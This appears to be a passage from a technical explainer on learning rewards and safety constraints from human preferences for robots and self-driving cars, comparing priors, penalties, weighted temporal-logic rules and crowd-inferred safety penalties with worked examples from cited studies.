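The correction had to cancel some of the reward for standing still before the robot could learn to walk. The robot learned more slowly than with a simple hand-written reward for staying upright, but it still did better than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from choices. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three kinds of prior.

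Every term in the walking reward had a plausible sign, because speed, balance and height are all worth rewarding. A person checking the terms one by one would therefore miss the fault, which only becomes visible when one works out what a robot would do to maximise their sum. Comparing the total reward for a few extreme behaviours, such as standing still, falling over and walking, would have exposed it before training.

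Cao and colleagues also tried a deliberately backwards prior, which rewarded a robot arm for keeping away from a button it was supposed to press. The corrected reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly within 50,000 training steps. This took about 500 answers, given 50 at a time every 5,000 steps by a program that made no mistakes. The robot eventually succeeded every time. A backwards prior is still informative because the network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn to reverse it. But when the task was to unlock a door, the robot learned more slowly with the backwards prior than with PEBBLE, which used no prior.

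The correction can also be too small. The network's output always lies between −1 and 1, so it could not cancel a much larger difference in prior reward between good and bad behaviour. The researchers therefore shrink large priors, which would otherwise act like hard constraints.

A good prior protects against mistakes in the answers. In the button task, the researchers reversed 10% of the answers at random. A standard method then succeeded 16% of the time on its own, 91% with GPT-5's reward as a prior, and 99% with a hand-written one. With 15% of the answers reversed, those rates fell to 2%, 49% and 46%.

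### How many answers a wrong prior costs

Five hundred answers are practical to collect from a program, but a passenger may give only fifteen. A linear reward has far fewer unknowns than a neural network, so correcting the wrong sign on one weight can take far fewer than five hundred answers. The number depends mainly on how easy the queries are to answer.

The next table returns to the 99-to-1 prior and a person whose weight really is reversed. It shows how many more correct answers than incorrect ones are needed before the reversed weight becomes the more probable one, and how many answers it takes on average to reach that difference.

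| Share of answers that are correct | Lead needed | Average answers needed | Average answers needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 73% | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| 58% | 15 | 95 | 6 |

The last row uses the accuracy from the earlier example, in which pairs of trajectories differed only slightly in road time. A passenger who answers fifteen such queries would almost never overturn the prior, so it would have nearly the same effect as a sign limit. Raising the prior odds tenfold, to 999 to 1, increases the required lead by one answer when people are right 85% of the time and by seven when they are right 58% of the time. An engineer therefore needs to know how accurately people answer before choosing the odds.

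These figures assume that every query concerns the disputed weight, but a learner that selects queries by information gain will tend to avoid it. At 85% accuracy, a query about the weight's sign yields 0.39 bits if the learner gives the two signs even odds, but only 0.017 bits if it gives them odds of 99 to 1, so almost any other query looks more useful. Selecting by information gain directed the robot's questions to neglected features, but it also directs them away from a weight when the robot is confident of the wrong sign.

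Reserving one query to test each strong assumption would make such mistakes easier to find. One contrary answer raises the chance that a weight is reversed only from 1% to 5%, but it makes the next query about that weight five times as informative, so the learner is more likely to ask it.

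## Safety rules kept outside the learned weights

Enough answers will override a prior. This helps when a passenger has unusual tastes, but it is a drawback when people keep choosing the faster and more dangerous trajectory. A third remedy is to learn only the driving style from people's choices and use separate rules to limit what the car may do. A passenger's answers could then make the car brisk or gentle, but could never make it roll through a stop sign.

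### Penalties and constraints

An engineer can add a safety rule to the reward as a penalty or keep it separate as a constraint. A penalty lowers the reward for each violation, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A constraint prevents this by removing the forbidden trajectories before the planner compares the rest.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and has three options. The engineer allows a danger of at most 1.

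| Option | Progress | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| Pass slowly | 4 | 0.9 |
| Pass fast | 10 | 2 |

The constraint rules out passing fast, so the car passes slowly, which is the better of the two remaining options. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty of λ for each unit of danger, each option's score is its progress minus λ times its danger. No value of λ then makes the car pass slowly. It passes fast if λ is below 5 and waits if λ is above 5.

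With a penalty of 6, the car waits. But if the passenger is in a hurry and progress counts double, passing fast scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the same penalty no longer prevents it. With the constraint, the car still passes slowly.

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, found both problems in a version of Driver. They gave the car the goal of holding a target speed and encoded norms, such as staying in a lane and keeping away from other cars, as either a penalty or a constraint. When they changed the goal to pulling over to the right, the old penalty was too strong and the car failed to pull over. When they instead blocked the road with three vehicles, the old penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive through them to keep its speed. With the constraint, the car pulled over in the first case and stopped before the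 blockage in the second, without any retuning. Each situation needed a different penalty, and even with the smallest penalty they found that kept the car within the limit, it earned less reward than with the constraint.

### Giving a rule a score

Traffic rules often involve time. A car must *always* stay on the road, or wait *until* a pedestrian has crossed. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score is the margin. If d is the car's distance inside the edge of the road, the rule d ≥ 0 has the score d at each moment, and longer rules build on that:

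| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Always X | The lowest score of X at any moment |
| At some point X | The highest score of X at any moment |
| X and Y | The lower of the two scores |
| X or Y | The higher of the two scores |
| Not X | The score of X with its sign reversed |

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use a version with weights, which they learn from pairwise choices. Each part of a rule, and each moment in time, has a positive weight that multiplies its score before the program takes the lowest or highest. For two parts joined by "and",

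score(X and Y) = min(w₁ × score(X), w₂ × score(Y)).

Multiplying a score by a positive weight never changes its sign. The lower of two scores is negative exactly when at least one of them is negative, so the weights can't change the sign of the result. The same is true of the higher of two scores, and so of every step of a longer rule. Whatever the weights, a trajectory that breaks the rule scores below zero and one that keeps it with some margin scores above zero.

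The example rule is "always stay on the road, and always keep at least 2 metres from other cars". The table gives each trajectory's smallest margin, in metres, for each part of the rule. Trajectory G leaves the road by half a metre but stays far from the other cars. The last column shows an ordinary linear reward for comparison.

| Trajectory | Road margin | Gap margin | Score, weights (1, 0.5) | Score, weights (0.5, 1) | Linear reward, weights (0.5, 1) |
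|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| G | −0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 5.75 |

The first set of weights describes someone who prefers E for its wider gap, and the second describes someone who prefers F because it stays further from the edge. Both sets of weights rank G last. The linear reward ranks G first, even though both its weights have sensible signs, because G's wide gap outweighs the penalty for leaving the road. Preventing this with a limit on the ratio of the weights would require a number for the trade-off between gap and staying on the road, which the temporal-logic rule does not need.

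### Drivers at a stop sign

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on two rules. The first required the car to stop at a stop sign and never reverse. When a pedestrian was at a crossing, the second required the car to keep below a speed limit and to stay short of the crossing until the pedestrian had gone.

The stop-sign rule includes the condition "speed equals zero", which a car can't satisfy by any margin. The best possible score for this condition is zero, so every lawful trajectory would score zero under any weights, and the learner could not rank them. The researchers replaced the condition with an indicator worth plus infinity when the car is at rest and minus infinity when it isn't. The scores of lawful trajectories then depend only on the rest of the rule, and unlawful trajectories score minus infinity.

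For each rule, eight people aged 25 to 35 compared 50 pairs of lawful trajectories. For each person, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that matched the most answers. The table compares its accuracy on answers not used to choose the weights with that of two standard methods.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | 77.0% | 91.4% |
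| Logistic choice model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The rule therefore did not reduce accuracy. For one participant, the researchers then paired lawful trajectories at the stop sign with 100 unlawful ones. The logistic model chose the lawful trajectory in only 40% of these pairs and the classifier in 31%, both worse than guessing. Both models had the unweighted rule score among their features, but their training data included only lawful trajectories, for which that score never fell below zero. After training on 50 pairs that included an unlawful trajectory, the logistic model chose the lawful one 87% of the time and the classifier 100%. The temporal-logic method scored 100% in both cases, which its design guarantees.

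The rule's advantage is largest where unlawful examples are hard to produce or unrealistic, because elsewhere a simulator can supply them, as it did here. The proof also covers every pair, while the classifier's 100% score comes from a test of only 50 pairs.

Some drivers prefer a rolling stop. If one of them chose it over a full stop, no positive weights could fit that answer, so the program would select weights that fit as many of the other answers as possible. This would overrule the driver's preference, just as a sign limit overrules the passenger who likes longer trips, but in the driver's case the law requires a full stop.

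People found comparing fifty pairs tiring, so in a follow-up, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues chose questions by information gain and asked only about lawful trajectories. Participants used an immersive driving simulator to compare ways of overtaking and of approaching a pedestrian crossing. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used in training and 79% of later ones.

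### What the rule leaves out

The stop-sign rule refers only to the car's position and speed, so a car that hit a pedestrian on its way to a perfect stop would still satisfy the rule and get a positive score. The proof guarantees only that the car satisfies the formula, which leaves out any danger its author didn't think of.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the car can either leave the road, as in G, or stay on it and crash. Call the crash trajectory H. It stays 1 metre inside the edge, but its gap shrinks to nothing, so its gap margin is −2. Both options break the rule and both scores are negative. A planner that picks the higher one lets the learned weights decide which part of the rule to break:

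| Weights (road, gap) | Score of G, leaves the road | Score of H, crashes | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 | G |
| (1, 0.2) | −0.5 | −0.4 | H |

When all the margins are positive, the part with the smaller weight is more likely to be the lowest, and the lowest part determines the score. A weight of 0.2 on the gap therefore describes someone who ranks lawful trajectories mainly by how much room they leave to other cars. In the emergency, the same small weight reduces the penalty for a crash, so the car hits the lorry when it uses the weights of the driver who cared most about the gap.

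Karagulle and colleagues warn in the simulator paper that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because a small weight makes a part more important in some formulas and less in others. This matters for safety in the emergency, when the car has to give up some of its rules. The engineer could avoid the problem by fixing the order in which the car gives them up, without using the learned weights.

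Another solution is to write the exception into the rule, as in "always stay on the road unless the lane is blocked and there is no time to stop". The pedestrian rule already has this conditional form. But someone has to foresee each exception, and an exception that is too loose creates a loophole. Without the words "and there is no time to stop", the car could use the verge to get round any delivery van blocking its lane.

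### Rankings, demonstrations and a motor race

Trying random weights can't guarantee that no better ones exist. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the search into a problem that standard software can solve exactly, given enough time. This is difficult because weights on nested parts of a rule multiply one another. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, but negative scores have no logarithm. The researchers therefore first discard every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score, since no weight could make such a part determine the result. If the remaining scores are all negative, the program uses their absolute values and swaps maximums and minimums.

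The method also accepts rankings and demonstrations as feedback. A ranking of 20 trajectories becomes 190 pairs. For demonstrations, the program looks for weights that score the demonstrated trajectories highly.

In the first test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two areas, go on to a third, and stay out of an unsafe square on the way. The researchers made up five pairwise preferences and learned weights from them. Reversing one preference changed the robot's route, and reversing all five changed it again. The researchers set the rule in every case, so the preferences affected only how the robot followed it.

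The second test, which did not involve safety, used Formula 1 races at Monza. The program learned from the finishing orders of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races, then predicted the order of the 2025 race from lap data. Its formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, distance to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. With all the cars included, it put 85.3% of the pairs of cars in the right order, compared with an average of 78.8% for random weights chosen by their fit to the earlier races. With only the cars that finished, it did slightly worse than the random weights, at 81.7% compared with 82.5%. The software stopped after four hours, so the learned weights may not have been the best possible.

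The method's accuracy depends heavily on what the formula's author includes. When lap times were left out, accuracy with all cars rose to 90.2% on the three earlier races but fell to 64.7% on the new one. A formula with a missing part can still fit past data well, just as a linear reward with a missing feature can. Karagulle and colleagues say their main limitation is that an expert must write the formulas, and suggest that language models might translate rules from ordinary language.

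### Learning the limit from people

Some norms are hard to write down. Few people could say exactly how close is too close when passing a cyclist, though many would recognise it. Researchers have therefore tried to learn such constraints from people's judgements.

Lindner and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the goal, such as holding a target speed, and that only the constraint is unknown. Written for trajectories, the problem is

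maximise θ · φ(A) subject to c · φ(A) ≤ τ,

where the engineer knows the goal weights θ and the program has to learn the constraint weights c and the limit τ. It asks whether particular ways of driving are acceptable, and concentrates on those that would beat the best one it already knows to be allowed. In Driver, it needed about 100,000 answers to find the right solution with a guarantee. Looser statistics reduced that to about 1,000 and still gave the right solution in tests, but even this is far more than one passenger would answer.

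The constraint is also a single weighted sum, so it still allows trade-offs between the features it covers. A car that keeps perfectly to its lane can drive closer to other cars and stay within the limit. Lindner and colleagues suggest using several constraints that must all hold, which would prevent such trade-offs.

Pairwise comparisons can teach a constraint too, but Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the usual logistic model underestimates danger. Their constraint limits the average cost of a trip, where cost measures danger. Suppose nine trips in ten have a cost of 10 and the tenth, which includes a crash, has a cost of 150. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A learner could rank all the trips correctly and recognise the tenth as unsafe, yet estimate its cost at 50. The estimated average would then be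 14, and the car would seem safe. Real costs often include a few very high values like this, because one collision tends to lead to others.

The method asks people to label each trajectory safe or unsafe as well as to compare pairs. Training then pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe trajectory beyond the limit by an extra margin, called a dead zone. This provably raises the estimates for unsafe trajectories, though not necessarily by the right amount. In one navigation task, a margin of 1 worked best and a margin of 2 made the robot too cautious. Later in training, the program adjusts the margin so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe.

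The new method kept the average true cost below the limit in all six simulated robot tasks, while the standard logistic model exceeded it in five. The new method also stayed within the limit in two highway driving tasks.

The program enforces the constraint with a penalty, which it raises while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers when the cost is below it. This automates the adjustment that Lindner and colleagues had to make for each situation. The penalty controls only the average cost, however, so a car could meet the limit with many careful trips and an occasional terrible one. A temporal-logic rule, by contrast, applies to each trajectory separately.

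Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes or contradictions. One driver in Bıyık and Sadigh's study regarded some collisions as near misses. If that driver labelled the trajectories, the learned limit would allow those collisions, and the car would follow this mistaken limit as a firm rule.

A milder approach keeps safety in the learned reward but gives choices made for safety more influence. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people comparing trajectories in a car-racing game can add a reason to each choice, for example that the car in the rejected trajectory drove onto the grass. In one suggested setting, the training target for the probability of the preferred trajectory is 75% for an ordinary choice and 100% for a choice made for safety. Under the logistic model,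 the 75% target corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 between the trajectories, while the 100% target always favours a larger gap. In experiments with real users, giving reasons could make the car safer in the respects people named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. Unsafe behaviour still only incurs a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

### What a crowd agrees on

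People who want different things from a car may still agree that it shouldn't crash. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to infer this agreement from ordinary comparisons, without asking about safety separately. They assume that each user's reward has a personal part and a shared part, which subtracts a penalty K at every unsafe step.

If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. For trajectories of L steps, it is sufficient that

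K > 2L × (the largest personal reward or loss in one step).

With 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the worst safe trajectory is worth −50 and the best unsafe one is worth 50 before the penalty K, so K has to exceed 100 for every safe trajectory to rank above every unsafe one. A single reward fitted to unlimited choices from users with such a penalty will also rank them this way. The penalty then works as a constraint, because no personal reward can outweigh it.

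But the single reward also reflects personal goals, especially those of whoever answers most. Lin and Brown prove that once one type of user supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking is identical to theirs. For example, if there are 100 trajectories and this type ranks at least 50 others between any two that users disagree about, a share above 66% is enough.

The method therefore separates the types of user by sorting their choices into groups. It learns a way of behaving from each group, then trains a controller to switch between these behaviours in a new task. The controller optimises only the new task's reward, but it should stay safe because every behaviour it can choose from is safe.

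In six simulated tasks, the violation score was scaled so that ignoring safety gave 1.00. The two versions of the method averaged 0.03 and 0.02, and they earned 93% and 92% as much task reward as a method that knew the true safety rule. The penalty in these experiments was only 10, because larger penalties hindered the robots' exploration. In one task with 64-step comparisons and personal rewards of up to 1 per step, the formula would have required a penalty of more than 128, so the method can work well even when the penalty is too small for its guarantee to apply.

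### If some users prefer unsafe behaviour

All the users in those experiments were simulated and shared the same safety penalty. If some users prefer unsafe behaviour, the guarantee no longer holds, and even a small group of them can matter.

With unlimited data, a single reward fitted to everyone ranks trajectories by how often users choose them over the others. Suppose all users rank nine safe trajectories in the same order, but careful users put an unsafe tenth one last and reckless users put it first. If a share q of users is reckless, the unsafe trajectory wins 9q of its nine comparisons on average. The least popular safe trajectory wins only against the unsafe one, and only among careful users, so it averages 1 − q wins. The unsafe trajectory therefore ranks higher when 9q > 1 − q, or when more than 10% of users are reckless. At that point, the most popular safe trajectory still comes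 first, but if traffic rules out every safe option except the least popular, the car will choose the unsafe one.

Keeping the groups apart prevents this averaging but creates a more direct risk. The reckless users' choices can form their own group, from which the program learns a reckless way of driving. The controller optimises only for the task, so it will use that behaviour whenever doing so improves task performance.

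Lin and Brown's extension to looser limits leads to the same conclusion. If users tolerate different total amounts of danger, the only limit they all share is that of the most permissive user. If a thousand users tolerate none and one tolerates 5, the shared limit is 5. A controller that switches between behaviours can exceed even that limit. For example, if one behaviour takes its only risk in the first step and another takes its only risk in the second, a controller that switches from the first behaviour to the second after one step takes both risks.

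Lin and Brown tested random errors by reversing some of the choices. Reversing more choices increased violations but hardly changed task performance, so a measure of task success would not have revealed the problem. Random errors are easier to handle than a group that consistently prefers danger, because they don't form a pattern that the program can learn. Lin and Brown acknowledge that inconsistent safety standards become more likely as a crowd grows, but they didn't test a consistently reckless group.

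Such groups exist outside simulations. Many LMArena voters preferred answers that complied with toxic requests, and two of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten drivers accepted collisions that the others rejected. An engineer could remove these people's choices before training, but would first have to decide which trajectories are unsafe, which the system was supposed to learn from the crowd's choices.
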